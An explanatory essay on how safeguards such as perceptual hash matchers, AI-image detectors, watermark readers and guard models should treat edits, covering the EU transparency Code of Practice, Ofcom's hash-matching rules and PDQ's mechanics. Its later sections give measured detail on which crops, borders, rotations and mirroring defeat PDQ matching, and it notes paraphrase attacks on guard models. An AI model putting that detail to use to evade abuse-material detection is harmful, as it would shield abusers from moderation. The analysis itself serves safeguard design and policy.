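# Can a list of meaning-preserving transformations define what AI safeguards should ignore?

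## What does it mean for a change to preserve meaning?

Online platforms and AI companies use automated safeguards for tasks such as blocking known images of child abuse, detecting AI-generated pictures and stopping chatbots from answering dangerous requests. People crop photographs, compress videos, take screenshots of posts and reword sentences, and most of these edits don't affect whether the content is acceptable. A good safeguard gives the same answer before and after such an edit. Engineers and regulators usually specify which edits a safeguard should ignore by listing them, for example crops, filters, resampling, compression and paraphrase. Whether a list is enough depends on what it means for content to stay "the same", which differs from one safeguard to the next.

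### Four safeguards

A hash matcher searches for copies of material that somebody has already judged. It reduces each uploaded image or video to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that is similar for similar-looking files, and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known material. Two fingerprints match if they differ by no more than a set limit, the match threshold. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Britain's communications regulator, describes shared databases for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images posted without consent. A miss (a false negative) lets such an image circulate again. A false match (a false positive, here two different images treated as the same) can get an innocent picture taken down or cast suspicion on whoever posted it. Loosening the threshold reduces misses but increases false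 matches. Morra and Lamberti (2019), in *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, considered a search for duplicates within a collection of a million images. That makes about 500 billion pairs, so an error rate of one in a billion still produces 500 false alarms.

An AI-image detector estimates from the picture itself whether a generative model made it, with no database to consult or planted signal to look for. It relies on the theory that such models leave traces that cameras do not. A detector can mistake a fabricated scene for a photograph or a real photograph for a synthetic image, and the second mistake is serious if the photograph is evidence of something. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which working groups under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann drafted to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, calls this technique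 "forensic detection" but leaves it optional. The working groups did not consider the detectors mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

A watermark reader looks for a signal that the content's maker put there on purpose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which an encoder alters each generated picture in a way that people cannot see, and a decoder later reports whether the alteration is present. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it. If an attacker removes the watermark, the reader fails to detect it and the picture loses its label. If an attacker forges one, the reader produces a false match and attributes a possibly incriminating picture to a company or user who had nothing to do with it. A watermark reader has a narrower task than an AI-image detector. A picture without Google's watermark may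 still come from another company's model, and a perfect detector could establish that a machine made a picture without establishing whose machine.

A guard model is a classifier that reads the prompts people send to a language model, or the answers it produces, and labels them safe or unsafe. It can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and both errors mattered in 2026 for Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company's own tests found the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make biological weapons. A single miss might therefore be catastrophic, so at launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to an older, less capable model. This also diverted harmless questions about lab results, symptoms and biology homework. Anthropic's *Improving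 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of six guard models, found that paraphrasing alone could also reverse their verdicts.

### Transformations, oracles and invariance

A transformation is an operation, such as cropping or paraphrasing, that turns one piece of content into another. Most transformations have a strength setting, such as the angle of a rotation, the quality level of a compressed file, or the share of the frame that a crop removes. A weaker transformation can be harder for the software to handle than a stronger one. Neural networks can perform worse on a slight tilt than on a quarter turn, which is why Gowal and colleagues object to tests that try each transformation at one fixed strength.

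Composition means applying several transformations one after another, which happens often. For example, taking a phone screenshot of a post shrinks the picture, surrounds it with buttons and comments, and compresses the result. Small steps that each look harmless also add up. If a crop keeps 90% of a picture's area, twenty such crops in a row leave about 12% of the original.

Now let x be a piece of content, T a transformation and f the safeguard, so that f(x) is its output for x. The safeguard is invariant to T when

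f(T(x)) = f(x).

Here f is the final verdict. An edit may slightly shift a fingerprint or a confidence score, but the verdict doesn't change as long as the fingerprint or score stays on the same side of the threshold.

A program that labels everything "safe" is invariant under every transformation, but it is useless. Deciding when invariance is desirable requires a standard of correctness outside the software, which researchers call the oracle. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the oracle as a function O that assigns every input its true label, or a "garbage" label if no real one fits. Nobody has such a function, so in their experiments on handwritten digits they asked a group of people to label the images and accepted a new label when more than 70% agreed on it.

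Given the oracle, a safeguard should satisfy f(T(x)) = f(x) whenever O(T(x)) = O(x). A change that leaves the oracle's verdict the same preserves meaning for the purpose at hand. When the oracle's verdict changes, a correct safeguard must change its verdict too. A safeguard can therefore fail by changing its verdict when the oracle's stays the same, or by keeping its verdict when the oracle's changes. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the second failure with an image of a 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to only 20 pixels, though an overly invariant classifier still labels it a 3.

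Whether a transformation preserves meaning also depends on the input. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8, but most people will read an upside-down 6 as a 9.

### Same origin, same picture, same verdict

People who call an edited file "the same" as the original may have any of three relations in mind.

Same origin concerns who or what made the content. No crop or filter can change that history, although an edit can destroy the evidence of it. Editing a camera photograph with a generative model adds a second origin to the first. Watermark readers and AI-image detectors are both meant to identify origin, and a panel of viewers is a poor way to check their results. Viewers cannot see an imperceptible watermark, and they may be unable to tell a good synthetic picture from a photograph. The correct answer comes from a record of how the file was made.

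Copy detection researchers also often define a copy by its origin. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) counts two images as copies if and only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image. Two photographs of a tower taken from the same spot a minute apart are not copies under this definition, however similar they look.

"Same picture" is a looser relation, and it comes in degrees. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) arranges these as nested levels. The narrowest contains only files that are identical in every bit. The wider levels add near-exact duplicates, whose differences people can hardly perceive, then edited copies of one source, then pictures of the same object, and finally pictures of the same kind of object. Where to draw the line depends on the purpose. Morra and Lamberti counted new photographs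 of the same scene as near-duplicates because they were studying insurance fraud, where a claimant might photograph the same damaged wall twice and claim for it twice. Many other researchers count only altered versions of one digital file, partly because "the same scene" is more subjective.

Text has the same problem. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) notes that there is no universal definition of a near-duplicate. Strict definitions allow two web pages to differ only in details such as timestamps, visitor counts and session numbers. Bernstein and Zobel's looser definition treats two pages as near-duplicates if users get the same information from both for all "reasonable queries". This is much closer to having the same meaning, but someone still has to decide which queries are reasonable.

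Two items have the same verdict under a policy when its rules call for treating them the same way. This is the relation moderators ultimately care about. Items that look nothing alike and come from different sources can get the same verdict, and changing a single word can change the verdict. Whether two items get the same verdict also depends on the rules in force. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, supplies the policy along with each conversation because safety standards vary so much between applications. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

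Guard models are meant to produce the verdict directly, whereas hash-matching software only compares images and has no access to what they depict. Ofcom explains that two similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not. A moderator judges the original image, and the platform applies that verdict to each new match. This works to the extent that the same picture deserves the same verdict. That assumption is about as safe as it could be for an image of child abuse, but it can fail for other material.

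### A caption cropped away

Suppose a health charity publishes a photograph of a bleach bottle next to a drinking glass, with a strip across the bottom that reads "Poison. This does not cure infections." Someone crops off the strip and posts the rest.

The picture's origin has not changed, and the charity's photographer is still the person who took it. If the charity's software had put a watermark in the picture, a good watermark reader should still find it. An inspector checking where the picture came from needs the same answer for both versions.

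People could disagree about whether the cropped version is the same picture. It keeps nearly all of the scene, and Morra and Lamberti include cropping among the edits that produce near-duplicates. But the two versions differ by the test of reasonable queries, because someone who asks whether bleach is a treatment can find an answer in the original but not in the crop.

The crop may well change the verdict. Under a policy against dangerous medical advice, the original is a public service, but the cropped version, posted among tips for home remedies, looks like a recommendation. A classifier that ignored the crop would make a mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a moderator bans the cropped version and adds its fingerprint to a database, a hash matcher with a loose threshold may remove the charity's warning too. Under a policy that concerned only nudity, the caption would be irrelevant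 and the crop harmless. The same edit therefore preserves meaning for a watermark reader and for the nudity rule, but not for the medical rule.

Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the audience as well as the policy. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates changes that people cannot distinguish from the original from changes that merely preserve its content. Its example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match, whose viewers will put up with odd cropping or a camera pointed at a television because they can still follow the fight. Someone who posts an intimate image to harass a person can also make noticeable edits, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

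### Three ways to specify harmless changes

Engineers and regulators have three usual ways to say which changes a safeguard should ignore.

People can specify which changes preserve meaning by listing operations and, if they are careful, a range of strengths for each. Gowal and colleagues use 30 "basic" transformations, including rotations, flips, brightness changes and overlaid text, which they chose because ordinary people can easily apply them on a phone or in a social media app. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* lists "typical processing operations" such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and rescanning a picture, with distortion that varies according to "underlying parameter settings".

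Designers can define harmless changes by setting a distance limit. They choose a numerical measure of the difference between two inputs and treat every change of size ε or less as harmless. The harmless versions of x are then all the inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, a set called a norm ball. For images, the measure might be the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any one pixel. Much of the research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to alter a system's output while people notice little or nothing, uses this kind of limit. A match threshold is also a distance limit, applied to fingerprints instead of pixels.

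Another way is to appoint a judge and call a change harmless if the judge gives the same verdict before and after it. The judge may be a panel of raters, a trained moderator or another model that stands in for human judges.

In practice, these methods are combined. The strengths of the transformations on the SynthID-Image list were based on human raters' judgments of whether a transformed picture still had reasonable quality and showed the same thing.

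## What do the lists in laws and codes say, and what do they leave open?

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be "robust", among other qualities. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a robust system can still tell marked content from other content after common alterations and after deliberate attacks. The EU's official list of harmless edits, which grew out of this requirement, appears in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

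The final version of the Code came out on 10 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026), less than two months before Article 50(2) took effect. Companies that choose to sign it can use it to show regulators how they comply, although signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories commit to marking most pictures, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A screenshot copies the picture but not the metadata stored with it in the file, so in practice keeping a picture marked depends mostly on the watermark.

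### The list of typical processing operations

Measure 3.3 of the Code requires marks and the tools that read them to be robust to "typical processing operations", which it sorts into three groups. The table arranges the examples by medium, though several, such as noise and recompression, apply to more than one.

| Group | Pictures and video | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place modification | adding or removing noise, filtering, recompression, screenshots, change of file format | voice enhancement | replacing words, swapping in lookalike characters |
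| Desynchronisation | mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation, change of aspect ratio | pitch shifting, time stretching | inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, translating into another language and back |
| Analogue copying | printing and scanning, filming a screen | playing a recording aloud and re-recording it | printing, scanning and character recognition |

The groups differ in what happens to the signal. A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with a position and a value. An in-place modification changes the pixels' values but not their positions; the Code's glossary gives raising the contrast as an example. Desynchronisation moves the pixels, as mirroring does, and may also change their values. A watermark reader that looks for a pattern spread across the grid must then locate the pattern before it can read it. Analogue copying converts the content from digital to analogue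 form and back.

The list doesn't distinguish edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it. Replacing a word counts as an in-place modification whether the new word is a synonym or an antonym. That is acceptable in a rule about watermarks, which concern origin, since a machine wrote the sentence either way. Copying the list into the specification for a guard model or a moderation rule would be a mistake, because some of the same edits can reverse the correct verdict there, as cropping the caption off the bleach photograph did.

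The text entries are hard to apply even to questions of origin. If someone paraphrases every sentence of an AI-written article by hand, the mark should survive, because paraphrasing is on the list. But at some point the article becomes largely that person's own writing, and the Code gives no indication of where that point is.

The Code also covers changes to one part of the content. Its example is a user who blurs faces for privacy before submitting a picture to the detection tool. The blur may remove the one thing a viewer wanted to know, who is in the picture, but the tool's answer about the picture's origin should stay the same.

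The list grew during drafting. The first draft, from December 2025, said that a watermark should withstand typical processing steps. JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, a summary of that draft, mentions only compression and cropping as examples. A second draft followed in March, and the European Commission (2026) took written comments on it until the end of that month. The final list has about twenty named operations in three groups, and each group still ends in "etc."

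Without that "etc.", the list would encourage companies to protect their watermarks against only the named edits, and it would go out of date when a popular app introduced a new effect. But the "etc." also means that a company cannot tell from the Code everything its watermark has to survive, and a regulator who objects to a missing test has to argue that the untested edit is "typical".

### What providers decide for themselves

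For the operations it does name, the Code doesn't specify strengths or a range of settings to test. One company could trim 5% from the edge of its pictures, another could cut away everything except a face, and both could report that they had tested cropping. The difference matters a lot for a watermark, because a small fragment of a picture contains much less of the signal than the whole.

The Code has no rule about combining operations either. A few entries, such as screenshots, already combine several, and printing and scanning adds blur, noise and a slight rotation together. Beyond these, providers choose which combinations to test. About eleven of the named operations apply to a still image. Applying two different ones in order gives 110 combinations, and applying three gives 990, without counting the different strengths of each operation. No provider will test all of them carefully,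 so the result depends on which ones it picks.

The Code also sets no threshold for passing. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates" on unaltered content and then use the same measures on altered content, but the Code doesn't say how low the rates must be. Even a very small rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. The Code also requires marks to keep their "intended performance levels" after editing, but it lets the provider decide what those levels are.

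The whole duty also applies only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The European Commission reads "technically feasible" as an objective test, so a small company can't use a lack of staff as an excuse. But no provider has to use a method that doesn't yet exist or isn't yet on the market, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. If no available watermark survives a thorough paraphrase, a provider whose watermark fails that test may still comply. The public can therefore infer from the list that companies should work on making marks survive each operation and test whether they do, but not that the marks will survive.

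The Code is fairly explicit about this for text. Signatories need not watermark passages shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For longer plain text, they may restrict the detection tool to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results may mislead ordinary users. Systems built into a product, such as a car's navigation system, can rely on metadata alone and are exempt from the robustness requirement if their output cannot leave the product.

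Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against internal benchmarks and industry best practice. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. An earlier draft was stricter about companies that preferred their own marking technique to the Code's. According to HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis published in March, such a company would have needed independently verified benchmarks to show that its technique worked as well. The final Code expects the company to use recognised benchmarks in the future and accepts documented internal testing until then.

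The national authorities that enforce the Act can review these tests and, on a reasoned request, get access to the marking and detection tools. The Code also requires testing under conditions "representative of real-world use". People routinely crop a picture, screenshot it and post it to an app that compresses it again, so an authority could fairly object if a company had tried each edit only once, separately and at a mild setting. That objection would rest on the authority's judgement about ordinary use, not on the list.

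### Edits made in bad faith

The Code has a separate duty for malicious behaviour, which names copying, removal, regeneration and modification attacks on marks. A copying attack puts one item's mark on another, which could make a real photograph look synthetic. In a regeneration attack, someone has a generative model redraw a picture, hoping to remove the watermark while keeping the scene.

The duty on malicious behaviour is worded more weakly than the duty on typical processing. Signatories "will ensure" that their marks are robust to typical processing, but for malicious behaviour they will ensure only that robustness "is assessed". They also choose which attacks to consider, based on which threats seem plausible for the type of content and how it spreads. The measure also changes to whether the system can verify that nobody has tampered with a mark. A detector might be good at spotting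 forged marks and still find nothing when an attacker has removed the mark completely.

Sorting edits by motive is hard because the same operation can serve either purpose. The list of typical operations includes lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". Yet the Code's glossary says people may exploit them to confuse text marking, and there seem to be few innocent reasons to scatter them through an English paragraph. Nearly everyone who crops or paraphrases does so innocently, but an attacker can do the same. The file that reaches the detector is the same whatever the person intended, so it gives no basis for labelling the edit. Yet the label determines the provider's duty, which is to assess an edit classed as an "attack" but to withstand one classed as "typical processing".

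### The AI Act's exemption for harmless editing

The AI Act contains its own attempt to define a change that doesn't matter. A provider has no duty to mark output where the AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not substantially alter the input data or "the semantics thereof". (There is a further exemption for uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations.)

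This exemption concerns whether an AI system's edits are significant enough to need a mark, while the Code's list concerns edits that anyone might make to content that already carries one. If a person writes an email and an AI tool fixes the spelling, the Act doesn't treat the email as AI-manipulated text. But if the same tool fixes the spelling of an article that a chatbot wrote, the article's existing watermark should survive.

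The term "standard editing" refers to a family of operations without listing them, so readers have to know which ones belong. The European Commission's press release on the guidelines gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. These are sensible examples, but even they can change meaning. Suppose a witness writes, "I didn't see nothing." A grammar tool could change this to "I didn't see anything", which is almost certainly what the witness meant, or to "I saw something", which reverses the testimony. Both are grammar corrections, so a rule based only on the type of operation would allow both.

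The words about semantics come much closer to the idea of preserving meaning. They concern the effect of a change rather than the tool that made it, so the reversed testimony could fall outside this exemption. But the European Commission lists the two exemptions separately, and a system needs only one of them. Read literally, the Act exempts a tool that counts as standard editing even when it alters the meaning. A court might well reject that reading, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on what the Act means.

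The phrase about altering the input "or the semantics thereof" also leaves unclear which kind of change to measure. An AI tool that sharpens a blurry photograph may change nearly every pixel while the scene stays the same, whereas deleting the word "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning by removing three letters. On the natural reading, a system qualifies only if it avoids substantial change to both the input and its meaning. That would disqualify the tool that deletes "not", but it might also disqualify the sharpening tool unless sharpening counts as standard editing, which depends on the unwritten list. There is no numerical threshold for "substantially", and it's difficult to see what threshold would suit both cases.

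Under the guidelines, content that mixes human and AI work needs a mark if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing. This stops people from avoiding the mark just by adding some human work, but it also makes the boundary of standard editing more important, because so much everyday writing and photography now passes through some AI tool.

### Filters and skin tone

A change of colour can be harmless under one rule and significant under another. The Code's list of typical processing includes "filtering", which the glossary doesn't define. Signal-processing engineers usually use the word for operations such as smoothing or sharpening, while most people think of a photo-app effect that makes a picture warmer, darker or more flattering. Both kinds of filtering change pixel values without moving the pixels, so both would fit the Code's definition of an in-place modification, as raising the contrast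 does.

The first draft of the Code also had rules for people who publish AI-altered content, and these treated colour differently. They counted colour adjustments that changed a picture's contextual meaning as AI alterations to disclose, and the draft gave skin tone as its example. If an AI tool darkens a suspect's face in a news picture, the picture can badly mislead its audience, even though every object is still where the camera recorded it.

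The final Code ties the duty to disclose to the Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers AI-generated or manipulated pictures, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An AI-darkened portrait of a real suspect would seem to meet this definition if viewers took it for an untouched photograph. The Code also encourages publishers to tell viewers what the AI system changed, such as a face, and providers to record the type of operation in the file's metadata. These suggestions are optional, but they let viewers judge an edit for themselves, so nobody has to decide in advance whether it was harmless.

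The two parts of the Code don't contradict each other. A watermark should survive a change of skin tone because the picture's origin is the same, and a publisher should disclose the change because the picture now gives a different impression. But a single list of harmless edits can't serve both purposes, because it would have to include colour adjustment for the watermark reader and exclude it for the publisher. Limiting the strength of the adjustment wouldn't solve this, since a slight shift that nobody would notice in a landscape can matter a great deal on a face.

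### Britain's rules for hash matching

The British regulator Ofcom instead writes codes of practice for online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. Its first code for illegal content, finalised in December 2024, recommended hash matching for known images of child sexual abuse (Smith, 2025, *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*). Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse extended the recommendation to intimate images shared without consent. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the minister responsible describes further changes that the government laid before Parliament in November 2026. They recommend hash matching for terrorist material, and for known child abuse material on pornography services. The changes would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety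 rules*).

These measures are only recommendations, although companies are under considerable pressure to follow them. According to a UK government memorandum, a company may do something else if it can show that the alternative is equally effective. But a company that follows every relevant measure counts as having complied with the law.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out the intimate-image measure, which covers, among others, high-risk services that specialise in pornography, offer file sharing or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom. The measure does not mention cropping, compression or screenshots, or name any other edit that a match must survive, and it sets no match threshold. Under the measure, a service should use "a suitable hash function" and an appropriate set of hashes, and should configure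 the system to balance precision and recall appropriately.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the system was looking for, and recall is the share of all such items that it flags. If a service flags 100 pictures and 90 of them are copies of known intimate images, its precision is 90%. If 120 such copies were on the service, its recall is 75%. A looser match threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. Under Ofcom's rule, the company has to consider this trade-off. Under the European list it does not, because a list of edits that detection should withstand deals only with misses.

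In striking the balance, a company has to consider the risk of harm on its service, the proportion of flagged items that are false positives, and how well its procedures catch those false positives. It must review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasoning. Two of the three considerations concern false matches, which are easier to count than misses because moderators can look at what the system flagged but don't see the edited copies that it missed. A company could estimate its misses by cropping and recompressing known images and checking which ones still match, but the measure does not include such a test. Even an incomplete list of edits would help here, because recall is hard to estimate without some idea of how people alter the images.

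If a company's set of hashes does not support perceptual matching for video, the measure allows it to use cryptographic hashes, which match only when two files are identical in every bit. Any edit to the file, even recompressing the video once, prevents a match. Exact matching can still catch unchanged reposts and produces almost no false matches, but it gives the victim little protection against an uploader who trims a second off the end.

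Other parts of the measure carefully address the risk of wrong matches. Some databases contain unverified hashes, meaning that nobody had established that the original was intimate image abuse when its hash was added. The first time a perceptual matcher finds a match with such a hash, the company should treat the picture as suspect and review it. If the company later changes the matcher's configuration, the next match with that hash counts as a first match again. This is sensible, because a looser threshold can match pictures that the old setting would not have. After that first match, the company may remove later matches without reviewing each one, depending on how confident it is in the system, but human moderators should still check an appropriate proportion.

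A similar rule applies to removing a hash from the database. Suppose a moderator opens a flagged picture and finds a harmless beach photograph. Either the hash was added to the database by mistake, or the matcher has confused the photograph with a different picture that is abusive. Deleting the hash would correct the first error, but in the second case it would stop the matcher from detecting a picture of a victim. Ofcom therefore lets the company draw a conclusion about the hash from the flagged picture only if it reasonably believes that the picture's hash exactly matches the one in the database. If the hashes are merely close, the company needs other grounds, such as a look at the original picture.

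Under a related proposal, which Ofcom called "principles-based", large platforms would assess and adopt technology to detect fraud and other illegal behaviour. Smith, who writes about internet law, objected that the proposal described a process of evaluating and configuring technology but set no concrete parameters, whereas human rights law requires rules that restrict expression to be clear and certain. The hash-matching measure is more definite, since it names the technology and sets out when people must review matches. But a user whose picture a platform removes still cannot find out from the code how close a resemblance counts as a match.

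Numerical standards may come through another power in the Online Safety Act, the Technology Notice, which lets Ofcom require a service to adopt accredited technology. Before Ofcom can issue a notice, the Secretary of State must approve and publish minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit technologies that meet them. Ofcom published its final advice on these notices in May 2026.

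## How well does hash matching survive ordinary edits?

Britain's hash-matching measure lets each company choose "a suitable hash function", so the edits that a match survives depend on the function it chooses. The best-known functions for images are Meta's PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. PDQ is the easiest to examine, because Meta (then called Facebook) published its code in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that PDQ owed much to an older algorithm, pHash, although the company's engineers built PDQ from scratch.

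### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ computes its hash from the picture as displayed, not from the file's bytes, so converting a JPEG to another format rewrites the whole file but hardly changes PDQ's input.

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels. Large and small copies of one picture are nearly the same from here on.
2. It replaces each pixel's colour with a brightness, calculated as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A change of tint that leaves the brightness alone disappears at this step.
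3. It blurs the picture and reduces it to a grid of 64 × 64 cells. For a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, as a comment in the source file *pdq hasher.go* works out, each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Random noise mostly cancels out over the 256 pixels in a block, and so do the small errors that compression introduces.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present. PDQ keeps the 256 coefficients for the broadest patterns and discards the other 3,840, which removes most small lettering and fine texture.
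5. It finds the median of the 256 coefficients and writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for the rest. Doubling the contrast doubles the coefficients and the median alike, so the bits stay the same unless some pixels reach pure black or white. Adding equal brightness to every pixel affects at most one coefficient.

The software also calculates a quality score, which is low for pictures with few features, such as a photograph of a blank wall. Fingerprints of such pictures are not much use for matching.

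To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their fingerprints differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, the strings 1011 and 1001 have a distance of 1. PDQ's own instructions, quoted in the documentation on pkg.go.dev, recommend treating a distance of 31 or less as a match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by Australian police and university researchers, gives the limit as 30. The two limits produce the same matches for normal fingerprints, because the median splits the bits evenly, giving each fingerprint 128 ones, and two strings with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places.

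None of the five steps corrects for movement. If someone trims 5% from every side of a picture, the software stretches what remains over the same 64 × 64 grid, so a lamp post near the left edge moves by up to three cells. The finest patterns that PDQ keeps change from light to dark about every four cells, so the lamp post may move from a light stripe to a dark one and push the coefficient in the opposite direction. Broad patterns are affected less because three cells are a small part of their width. Adding a border or rotating the picture causes similar problems.

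Mirroring has an especially neat effect. The transform multiplies the brightness in column x of the grid by cos(π(2x + 1)u/2N), where N is 64 and u is the number of the pattern. Mirroring swaps column x with column N − 1 − x, and

cos(π(2(N − 1 − x) + 1)u/2N) = (−1)^u cos(π(2x + 1)u/2N).

The coefficients with odd u therefore change sign, and the rest don't. The median is usually near zero, so a sign change usually flips the bit. About half the bits flip, so the hashes of a picture and its mirror image are as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures.

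This also means that correcting for mirroring takes little computation. According to the notes for a version of PDQ listed on Code Maven, software can get the mirrored picture's fingerprint by negating alternate columns of the transform, without processing the picture again. Similar shortcuts work for quarter turns, and there are only eight combinations of quarter turns and mirrorings to check. Crops and small rotations vary continuously, so no short set of extra fingerprints covers them all.

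### The arithmetic of the threshold

Suppose each of the 256 bits were an independent coin toss. Two unrelated fingerprints would then differ in 256 × ½ = 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below that average. The probability that an unrelated pair comes so close is

(C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)) / 2^256 ≈ 8 × 10^−38,

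where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. A platform that compared a billion uploads with ten million known fingerprints would make 10^16 comparisons, and it could still expect no false matches at all.

*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) checked this against about 50 million pairs of different Flickr photographs. The average distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2, which is close to the coin-toss model. But these two numbers mostly describe typical pairs, and false matches come from the rare pairs with the smallest distances. The closest pair differed by only 10 bits, which coin tosses would almost never produce in 50 million tries. That pair may well have been two versions of one photograph, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files.

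Still, different pictures often share a layout. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. Dalins and colleagues found that some of PDQ's bits were biased towards 0 or 1, particularly in their collection of child abuse images. The coin-toss figure is therefore best read as the false match rate under ideal conditions.

### What happens to each kind of edit

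Most public measurements by type of edit date from 2019 to 2024, and companies have changed some of the software since. McKeown and Buchanan edited 250,000 Flickr photographs in seven ways and measured how far each edit moved the photograph's PDQ fingerprint. The table's last column shows the coin-toss model's results for the average distances they found.

| Edit | Average distance, in bits | Chance that an unrelated picture is at least as close |
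|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression to 30% quality | 2.4 | below 10^−37 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 | below 10^−37 |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 × 96 pixels | 18 | below 10^−37 |
| Small visible logo with text | 26 | below 10^−37 |
| Trimming 5% from every side | 83 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Black border, 30 pixels wide | 101 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Mirroring | 127 | about 1 in 2 |

The average distances for the first four edits are within the threshold of 31 bits, and those for the others are far beyond it. But some copies fail even when the average for their edit is within the threshold. Distances for the logo edit had a standard deviation of about 12 bits, so a sizeable minority of those copies would not match. Even compression changed one picture's fingerprint by 114 bits.

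The table also shows why a company can't loosen the threshold until it covers every edit on a list. A threshold of 83 would catch only about half of the trimmed copies, and with 10^16 comparisons it would produce about 100 million false matches, even if the bits behaved like ideal coin tosses. A threshold loose enough to catch most pictures with borders would match almost any upload to something in a large database.

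Screenshots of posts usually add a border, so plain PDQ is likely to miss many of them unless other software extracts the picture first. McKeown and Buchanan recommend preparing bordered and mirrored pictures before hashing them. This is sensible, but each fix handles only an edit that somebody has already thought of.

Dalins and colleagues used a more realistic collection of 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations. Police had reviewed every image and classed it as child abuse material. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the copies still matched, and almost 95% had exactly the same fingerprint. Nearly all thumbnails with a longer side of 256 pixels matched too, but results were much worse at 32 pixels, where people can hardly make out the picture either. Adding short text in a corner usually changed the fingerprint by fewer than 10 bits.

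Just over half of the copies with the police logo failed to match. That logo was opaque and colourful, and its size was a quarter of the picture's shorter side. McKeown and Buchanan's logo was smaller, at a tenth of the picture's height, and copies with it were within the threshold on average. A list entry worded only as "adding a logo" would cover both.

Cropping disrupted matching even more. Removing less than 5% of the picture pushed its fingerprint's distance from the original past the threshold, and removing around 20% made the distance close to that between unrelated pictures. Rotation beyond about 5 degrees had a similar effect. Adding fingerprints for mirrored and turned versions brought the closest one to within about 57 bits of the original on average, but using them would have required a threshold near 60, which Dalins and colleagues warned would slow down searches and increase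 false matches.

They also wrote that rotation and cropping "should reasonably be regarded as adversarial", meaning that people do them to avoid detection. The European Code, by contrast, lists both as typical processing for watermarks. If a list for hash matching didn't specify which edits are ordinary and which are adversarial, a vendor could make a weak matcher look robust by classing the edits it fails on as adversarial.

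Video matching can also fail after a simple edit. Facebook's companion to PDQ, TMK+PDQF, converts a video to 15 frames a second, calculates PDQ-like numbers for each frame and averages them over different periods. In a test on 3,366 police videos, it worked well after changes to lower bitrates, smaller frames and new file formats. But adding a five-second title screen at the start sharply reduced the number of matches, although every frame of the original footage was still there.

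### How PhotoDNA and NeuralHash differ

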